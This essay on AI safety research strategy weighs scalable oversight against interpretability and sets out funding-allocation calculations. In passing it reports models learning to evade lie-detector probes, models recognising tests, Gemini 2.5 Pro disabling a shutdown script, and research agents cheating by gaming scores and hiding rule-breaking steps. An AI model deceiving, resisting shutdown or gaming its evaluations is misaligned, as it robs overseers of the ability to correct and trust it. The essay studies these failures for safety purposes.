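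### Critics who know no more than the judge

A critic that is too weak is the easiest cause to identify. Researchers can have the critic and the judge separately assess the same solutions to problems with known answers. If the critic does no better than the judge, researchers can substitute a stronger critic and keep the same judge. An improvement would show that the first critic was the problem.

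Better models may solve this problem without a change of method. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that in debate, the overseer's performance rose with its general capability, while that of the system trying to deceive it stayed constant. The experiment assumed that both debaters would argue as the rules required. It also measured the overseer's capability rather than the critic's lead over the judge, and that lead might not grow if developers upgraded both at once.

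Probes might help in the meantime. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent* reports that reasoning models' hidden states contain information about whether an answer will be correct before the model writes out the relevant reasoning. A probe on the solver might therefore catch mistakes that an equally capable critic would miss. Developers would have to train the probe on answers they could check, then test whether it still worked on answers they couldn't check.

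### A probe that helps people label data

Some projects can combine interpretability with scalable oversight. The combination with the most evidence uses a probe to improve the labels in preference training. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested it at the research organisation FAR.AI in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

Reliable but expensive reviewers first label a small part of the data, 5% by default, and developers use those labels to train a lie-detecting probe. The probe then scans the remaining responses, sending those it flags to an expensive reviewer and the rest to a cheap one. The experiment simulated both kinds of reviewer. The cheap reviewer preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, while the expensive one preferred a flagged lie about 12% of the time.

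This arrangement still rewards any lie the probe misses, so a model could learn either to be honest or to evade detection. Cundy and Gleave observed both. When they used reinforcement learning that let the model try new responses, some models learned to evade the probe and lied more than 85% of the time. Models learned to be honest if the probe caught enough lies or training kept them close enough to their starting point. Training on fixed pairs of responses kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

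*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. When the probe caught 99% of lies in the training data, the share of responses containing an undetected lie fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. The paper interprets this as evidence that probes can remain effective as models become more capable. The trend is encouraging, but part of it is due to the larger models being less deceptive before reinforcement learning began, and the result for the largest model comes from a single training run.

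The probe did much worse when its training data didn't match the task. For Qwen models, probes trained on a different dataset flagged more than 30% of truthful responses when set to catch 90% of lies. In another test, a probe trained on text from other models flagged over half of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's truthful responses when set to catch a high share of lies.

False alarms may do less harm than those figures suggest. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried penalising every flagged response without sending it to an expensive reviewer. The resulting models were about as honest, even in a test where the probe flagged up to roughly half of the truthful responses. But the researchers didn't measure whether this training damaged the models' other abilities.

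The experiments don't show that the overseer needed access to the model's internals. Every lie contradicted something in the conversation, so a language model reading the same text might have caught it, but Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't compare the probe with one. The method also needs some correct labels, so it can reduce the amount of expert labelling required but can't help where nobody can label correctly.

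### Other combinations

Methods that use a model's internal states have had mixed results in weak-to-strong training. EleutherAI's probes didn't help, but contrast-consistent search contributed to one of the more successful automated methods. Burns and colleagues suggest training the student on weak labels first, which makes the right answers easier to read from its internal states, and then using a probe to extract them. The probe's 78% accuracy shows that this approach has potential, but they trained it on correct labels, and researchers still need to find a probe that works without them.

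Debate could also help researchers check the results of interpretability tools. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses one AI agent to extract features from a language model and another to propose, test and revise explanations of them. The agents work together, so neither has an incentive to prove an explanation wrong. *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (2025) uses exchanges of arguments, but to explain image classifiers rather than language models.

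Nobody seems to have tested whether an opponent helps a judge reject a false explanation of a language model's features. Debate should be well suited to this, because a critic could name a text on which the explanation predicts that a feature will be active, and anyone could run the model to check whether it is. The experiment would take few resources, and a good result would benefit both debate and interpretability research.

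### Checking an answer without looking inside

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* argues that, for some tasks, an overseer can check the consequences of a model's answer without knowing how the model reached it. The overseer chooses a series of checks and asks the model for the details needed to carry them out. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a wrong answer, whatever the model says in reply. The overseer rejects the answer if any check fails and accepts it after enough have passed, so fluent writing does not count in its favor.

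If the stated error rates are correct, the chance of accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit whatever strategy the model uses. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large matrices. Freivalds' test multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector and catches a wrong product at least half the time. A wrong product has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five tests, assuming the reviewer does the arithmetic correctly.

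The method works much less well when an error affects only one check. If a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one of them, a randomly chosen check finds the problem 5% of the time. Reducing the chance of missing it below 5% would take 59 independent random checks, so the reviewer might as well go through all 20 requirements.

Extra checks also make the reviewer more likely to reject a true claim by mistake. If the model and reviewer both act correctly in 98% of rounds, the guaranteed minimum chance of accepting a true claim is about 90% after five rounds but 30% after 59. This approach therefore shares debate's difficulty in catching a single flaw among many sound steps, although it avoids the problem of persuasive style.

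The evidence from language models is mixed. In simulations, one model answered difficult science and general-knowledge questions and a second played the reviewer. With some pairs of models, answers that the reviewer accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest, but with others they were not. When the researchers told the first model to defend wrong answers, the reviewer rejected most of them. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliably a human could do the checks.

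Where good checks exist, designing more of them may be a better use of money than either debate or interpretability. But checks can assess only claims that are definitely true or false. To uncover a harmful tendency that a model never mentions, an overseer would still need an audit, with or without access to the model's internals.

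## How strong must the evidence be, and how much should move?

Even a convincing bad result for scalable oversight would justify a large move only if interpretability and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) still looked as promising as before. Some bad results would make them look less promising too. The right move also depends on where people work now, and far more people already work on interpretability than on debate and weak-to-strong training.

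### An illustrative calculation

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 60% chance that researchers can make scalable oversight work. A planned experiment has a 15% chance of a bad result if they can and a 60% chance if they can't. After a bad result, the funder's belief should be

(0.6 × 0.15) / (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.33 ≈ 0.27

The funder also has to divide a budget between oversight and the alternative, which here means interpretability and ELK together. Suppose the alternative has a 30% chance of working and success in either field would be equally valuable. Suppose also that each field's expected value grows with the square root of its resources, so that four times the money achieves twice as much. If oversight has probability p and receives a share x of the budget, and the alternative has probability q, the total expected value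 is

p√x + q√(1 − x)

This is highest when x = p² / (p² + q²). Before the experiment, oversight's best share is 0.36 / 0.45, or 80%. After a bad result it is about 45%, so roughly a third of the whole budget should move.

That answer assumes the experiment revealed nothing about the alternative. For example, if the student model failed because it lacked the relevant knowledge, a probe couldn't find that knowledge either. If the bad result also lowers the alternative's chance from 0.3 to 0.2, oversight's best share falls only to about 65%.

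The two programmes might also be useless without each other, if overseers need debate to train a model and interpretability to check that the training worked. Their values would then multiply, giving pq√(x(1 − x)), which is highest at an equal split whatever p and q are. A bad result would make the whole effort less promising but wouldn't change how to divide the money. Real programmes probably depend on each other only partly. A probe, for example, can improve the labels used in preference training, but it can also be useful by itself.

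A partial move achieves most of the benefit. With the alternative at 0.3, cutting oversight's share from 80% to 45% after the bad result raises the expected value by about 7%. Cutting it only to 60% achieves more than four-fifths of that gain. If the alternative has fallen to 0.2, even the best move raises the expected value by only 1.4%, and reorganising the teams could easily lose more than that.

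### What the test is worth

The funder could pay for the experiment before dividing the budget. With the best split, the expected value is √(p² + q²), and with the alternative held at 0.3 the possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | Chance | Belief in oversight | Expected value of the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experiment | – | 0.60 | 0.671 |
| Bad result | 33% | 0.27 | 0.405 |
| Good result | 67% | 0.76 | 0.818 |

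The average value across the good and bad results, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.682, which is 1.7% more than without the experiment. Because value grows with the square root of money, the funder would need a budget about 3% larger to match that gain without the experiment. So the experiment is worth running if it costs less than about 3% of the budget. For a fund the size of UK AISI's £27 million Alignment Project, that would be about £800,000.

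The experiment is worth much less if its result moves the funder's estimates for both fields in the same direction. Suppose a bad result lowers the estimate for the alternative to 0.2. A good result must then raise it to about 0.35, because the two outcomes, weighted by probability, must average to the funder's starting estimate of 0.3. The experiment is then worth only about 0.6% of the budget, or £150,000 for the same fund. A test that can distinguish a failure specific to oversight from one that interpretability would share is therefore worth several times as much as a test that only produces another low score.

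### Which inputs matter

The share of resources that should move depends most on how often a bad result would occur even if oversight could work. The alternative's chance of success affects how much should remain in oversight, but barely changes the size of the move unless the result changes that chance. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Belief after a bad result | Oversight's best share, before → after |
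|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.27 | 80% → 45% |
| Chance of a bad result if oversight can work: 0.05 | 0.11 | 80% → 12% |
| Chance of a bad result if oversight can work: 0.4 | 0.50 | 80% → 74% |
| Initial belief in oversight: 0.8 | 0.50 | 88% → 74% |
| Alternative at 0.4 throughout | 0.27 | 69% → 32% |
| Value grows with resources to the power 0.75 instead of 0.5 | 0.27 | 94% → 41% |

The weak-to-strong experiments suggest that 0.4 is more realistic than 0.15 for a result based on a few hand-tuned methods. The automated search on Qwen models showed that a short search can produce a low score even when a much better method exists. The same low score after a long and competent search would be stronger evidence, so funders should give at least as much weight to how hard researchers looked as to the score.

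The chance that interpretability or latent-knowledge research will succeed is harder to estimate. Interpretability tools have yet to beat strong black-box methods at explaining behaviours that researchers did not plant, and ELK methods have yet to recover the truth when the people supplying the labels share a false belief. The calculation is meant to stop funders from setting this chance at 0.4 just because oversight results have been disappointing.

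### Where people work now

The example starts with 80% of the budget in oversight, but the real field looks very different. Besides the lines of work in the table near the start, Arb Research estimated the full-time staff behind several others that bear on the decision:

| Line of work | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Monitoring concepts inside models | 50–100 |
| Steering and other changes to activations | 20–100 |
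| Pragmatic interpretability (simple tools applied to specific safety problems) | 30–60 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 |
| Asymptotic guarantees (proofs that a safety process would work with enough resources, the approach of UK AISI's alignment team) | 5–10 |
| Heuristic explanations (the Alignment Research Center's approach) | 1–10 |
| Using AI systems to supervise stronger ones | 1–10 |

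The review's interpretability entries, including latent knowledge, total 380 to 930 people. Weak-to-strong training, asymptotic guarantees and AI supervision of stronger systems total 8 to 40. The review has no figure for debate, but even if debate employed 50 people, oversight would have between 6% and 19% of the combined staff, well below the 45% the example recommends after a bad result. On these figures, a bad result would weaken the case for expanding oversight but would not be a reason to shrink it.

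Much interpretability research is basic science that nobody proposes as a replacement for debate. The comparison is less clear if we count only work on latent knowledge, lie detectors, pragmatic interpretability and heuristic explanations. The alternative would then have between 61 and 160 people, and oversight's share would be between 27% and 60%.

Neither comparison is precise. Some people appear under several interpretability headings, so adding the entries counts them more than once. Arb Research used only public information, which probably misses some staff at AI companies. It also counted more than 500 people improving models through ordinary post-training, and some of them must be working on better feedback. But these errors would have to be very large to produce the 80% starting share in the example.

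Money is harder to divide because the review names funders but seldom gives amounts. It lists Google as the main funder of debate, and AI companies and EleutherAI's funders as the backers of weak-to-strong training. If that list is right, much of the money a bad result might free up belongs to companies, and an outside funder can redirect only its own grants.

### What moves easily and what doesn't

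Weak-to-strong researchers could probably move to interpretability quickly, since many already work in both fields. The three people the review names under weak-to-strong generalization, Joshua Engels, Nora Belrose and David Baek, also appear in its interpretability entries. They know how to train models and study activations.

Debate researchers have more varied skills. Someone who runs reinforcement learning experiments could help test whether a probe still works after a model is trained against it, and someone who recruits human judges could test whether explanations of a model's internals mislead people. A complexity theorist who designs debate protocols might be more useful working on the Alignment Research Center's mathematical problems than building probes. A funder who assumes every researcher would be equally productive after moving will overestimate the gain.

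Computing time is easier to move than people, but access to models may not be. An outside group can run debates between commercial models by paying for their responses. It can't read those models' activations unless the developer provides access, so the same money would buy interpretability research only on open models.

It's also easier to close a team than to rebuild it. In 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which had produced the 2023 weak-to-strong results. At the end of 2025, Arb Research listed no named successor and no public alignment agenda at the company. Researchers took their knowledge with them when they left. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team and later joined Anthropic, discussed its experiments in a talk called *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He said they shared a mistake about what to measure, and that a cleaner experiment could now compare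 oversight methods. Such lessons often don't appear in papers, so a new team would have to find the people who learned them or repeat their mistakes.

A rough estimate favors keeping a small group even after a bad result. Suppose replacing a ten-person team would consume ten person-years, counting recruitment and lost work. If the funder still thinks there is a 27% chance that oversight can work, and would want the team back on learning that it could, closing the team loses 2.7 person-years in expectation. Keeping two researchers for a year takes only two person-years, and they would still produce research.

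### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has already made a similar decision, although it moved resources within interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses specific safety problems, tries the simplest methods first and measures progress on "proxy tasks", which are objective tests that stand in for problems expected in future systems. It thinks the next researcher to join the field would usually achieve more this way, but it does not think ambitious reverse engineering should stop.

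One reason the team gave was that more capable models now show behaviour worth studying, such as recognising when they are being tested. Another was that ambitious work had made disappointing progress, and many existing techniques struggled with long reasoning and with models acting as agents. The team also wanted its research to pay off within about ten years, and gave particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence would arrive within two to five years.

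The team's main evidence came from sparse autoencoders, which had occupied it for most of 2024. The researchers first measured how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activations from a small number of features, and they improved that score but couldn't tell how much improvement would make the technique useful. They learned more by comparing autoencoders with simpler tools on practical tasks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but did worse than probes and steering when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. The team reduced its work on autoencoders because it thought they weren't useful enough to justify the field's level of investment.

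Two other cases support the same conclusion. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had fallen to zero, partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Steering it with a direction taken from a single pair of contrasting prompts raised the rate to about 8%, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. In the second case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals.

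These cases are good evidence against using sparse autoencoders for everything, but weaker evidence for the whole change of strategy. The team chose the cases in hindsight, and nobody compared the output of two similar teams, one using the old approach and one using the new. The Sonnet example supports a different approach. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic began that work out of curiosity about what steering would do. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but is wary of letting them guide the research.

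Critics also object that the new approach judges interpretability research, which takes extra effort because it examines a model's internals, against methods that ignore those internals. Work that mainly improves understanding may be dropped because it doesn't beat a simple baseline, even if the understanding would have proved useful later. Others worry that researchers will learn to do well on a proxy task after it has stopped representing the real problem. The team acknowledges that danger and advises people to keep looking for ways their tests could mislead them, but it is hard to know when a test has stopped being useful.

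A funder considering a move out of oversight can learn most from how the team in this precedent reached its decision. The team changed course after simpler methods beat the autoencoders on the same tasks, even though the autoencoders' own score had been improving. It kept its researchers and their skills. The team aims to check new directions after about two weeks and recommends extending an exploration only once if it has produced nothing testable. Two weeks would be too short for many debate-training experiments, but setting a deadline beforehand would help there too.

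The precedent is also a reason for caution about moving funds to interpretability if scalable oversight disappoints, because one of the leading interpretability teams was disappointed with its own most ambitious work.

### When machines can do the search

Cheap automated research weakens the case for abandoning a problem that has a good test. The clearest evidence so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), which used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten problems known to occur in small open models. These included deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Earlier that year, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) used an automated agent to fix a narrower set of problems.

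Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor and shared their results. A separate program scored the trained models on three to five tests of the problem. The agents couldn't see the test questions, copy behaviour from a stronger model or noticeably damage the trained model's general abilities. Their score was the geometric mean of their progress on all the tests, so it was zero if they failed to improve on even one.

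For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never used. Selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents could optimise for only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, spending up to eight hours on each. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the automated method closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while human ideas closed 20%.

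This comparison favours the agents because people submitted one idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The study includes a warning against treating it as a direct contest. The cost difference is more reliable. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Excluding processors, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost at most $960, which is less than the cost of eight hours of one researcher's time.

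A funder should therefore be slow to give up on weak-to-strong training for tasks with known answers. People can leave the search for better methods to agents and return if the agents find something. A bad result after such a search would also be stronger evidence, because it would be less likely if a good method existed.

But the study deliberately chose problems with good tests, and contrasts them with scalable oversight and ELK, where success is hard to measure. Automation therefore favours the measurable parts of every field, such as audits of planted behaviours and probes for models trained to give wrong answers, and doesn't favour ELK over debate. Human researchers are more valuable where someone still has to decide what a good test is. The August study supports this division of labour, because giving agents a human idea as a starting point did not improve their results, while all their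 work depended on tests that people had chosen.

Automated researchers also need close supervision. The team excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the tests, and others hid steps that broke the rules. Reviewers could define and look for these violations because the task had clear rules and scores. In a project to discover what a superhuman model knows, they might not recognise cheating.

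### What the main organisations have chosen

None of the four organisations most involved has published a rule for moving resources after a negative result, but their current work shows what they consider worth funding.

Anthropic has used interpretability in audits of its models, and it also supports automated research on weak-to-strong training. It has a further reason to want that training to succeed, because it suggests that better weak-to-strong methods could help train automated researchers to judge work that has no clear score, such as planning a research project. It also expects evaluation to become the main bottleneck as agents produce more ideas. If weak-to-strong training failed, part of Anthropic's plan for automating other safety research would be set back too.

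Google DeepMind also pursues both. Its researchers ran the main debate-training experiment while its interpretability team was turning to practical problems. The company expects people to need AI help to oversee more capable systems, so it has reason to continue some form of assisted oversight even if one version of debate fails.

UK AISI's alignment team concentrates on theoretical guarantees, including for debate, but other researchers at the institute use white-box methods to detect models that deliberately underperform on tests. The Alignment Research Center has concentrated its resources the most, with its small staff working on mathematical explanations of neural networks, but Christiano himself thinks it will probably not achieve its most ambitious goals in time.

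These choices are only weak evidence about which field deserves more money, since organisations tend to fund what their staff already do well. Still, the three larger organisations all support more than one approach, which is the best choice under the calculation when no approach has a high chance of success and each additional researcher adds less than the one before.

### A staged rule

A funder should decide in advance how it would shift resources in response to each kind of result. The thresholds here are judgment calls based on the failure criteria for weak-to-strong training and debate from the earlier sections.

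| Stage | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic study | One bad result from a fair test, such as less than 0.2 of a wide performance gap recovered, or judges doing worse than they would alone as both debaters improve | Spend up to 3% of the budget on finding the cause and searching for repairs; move nobody |
| Partial shift | The failure survives that search in two model families, and its cause is one the alternative doesn't share | Direct new posts and grants to the alternative, up to about 20% of the combined budget; keep existing teams |
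| Large shift | The method meets the full failure criterion, an independent group confirms it, and the alternative has passed a fair test of its own | Move towards the calculated split over several funding rounds; keep a small oversight team |
| Reversal | A repaired method succeeds on a production model and unfamiliar tasks, or the alternative fails its own test | Send the next round of money back to oversight and rebuild from the remaining team |

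If the diagnostic study finds that the model lacked the relevant knowledge, the money should go to new sources of correct answers. If only debate has failed, weak-to-strong training may be a better use of the money than interpretability or ELK. Oversight methods rest on different assumptions and can fail separately, although the calculation treats them as one programme.

The large shift requires independent confirmation because a second result can greatly change the best allocation. In the example, another bad result with the same probabilities would lower the estimated chance that oversight can work from 27% to about 9%, and oversight's best share of resources from 45% to about 8%. These figures apply only if the second experiment could have turned out differently. Repeating the first with the same models, prompts and training method would probably give the same low score whether or not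 oversight could work, so it should change the allocation very little.

Before a large shift, the alternative should also have to pass a test, because the people and money would be hard to move back. The tests described earlier are enough, with interpretability tested on behaviours nobody planted and ELK on questions that people are known to get wrong. If neither field has passed its test, a funder who has lost confidence in oversight can still make the partial shift, which captures most of the expected gain at lower risk.

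For weak-to-strong training, a reasonable threshold for reversal is recovering at least half of a wide performance gap on a production model, on tasks the method's designers could not use for tuning. For debate, human judges would have to be more accurate after hearing trained debaters than they were alone, and more accurate than people who simply accepted a good model's answer. The remaining oversight team should repeat these tests with each major model generation, since newer student models may have useful knowledge that earlier ones lacked.
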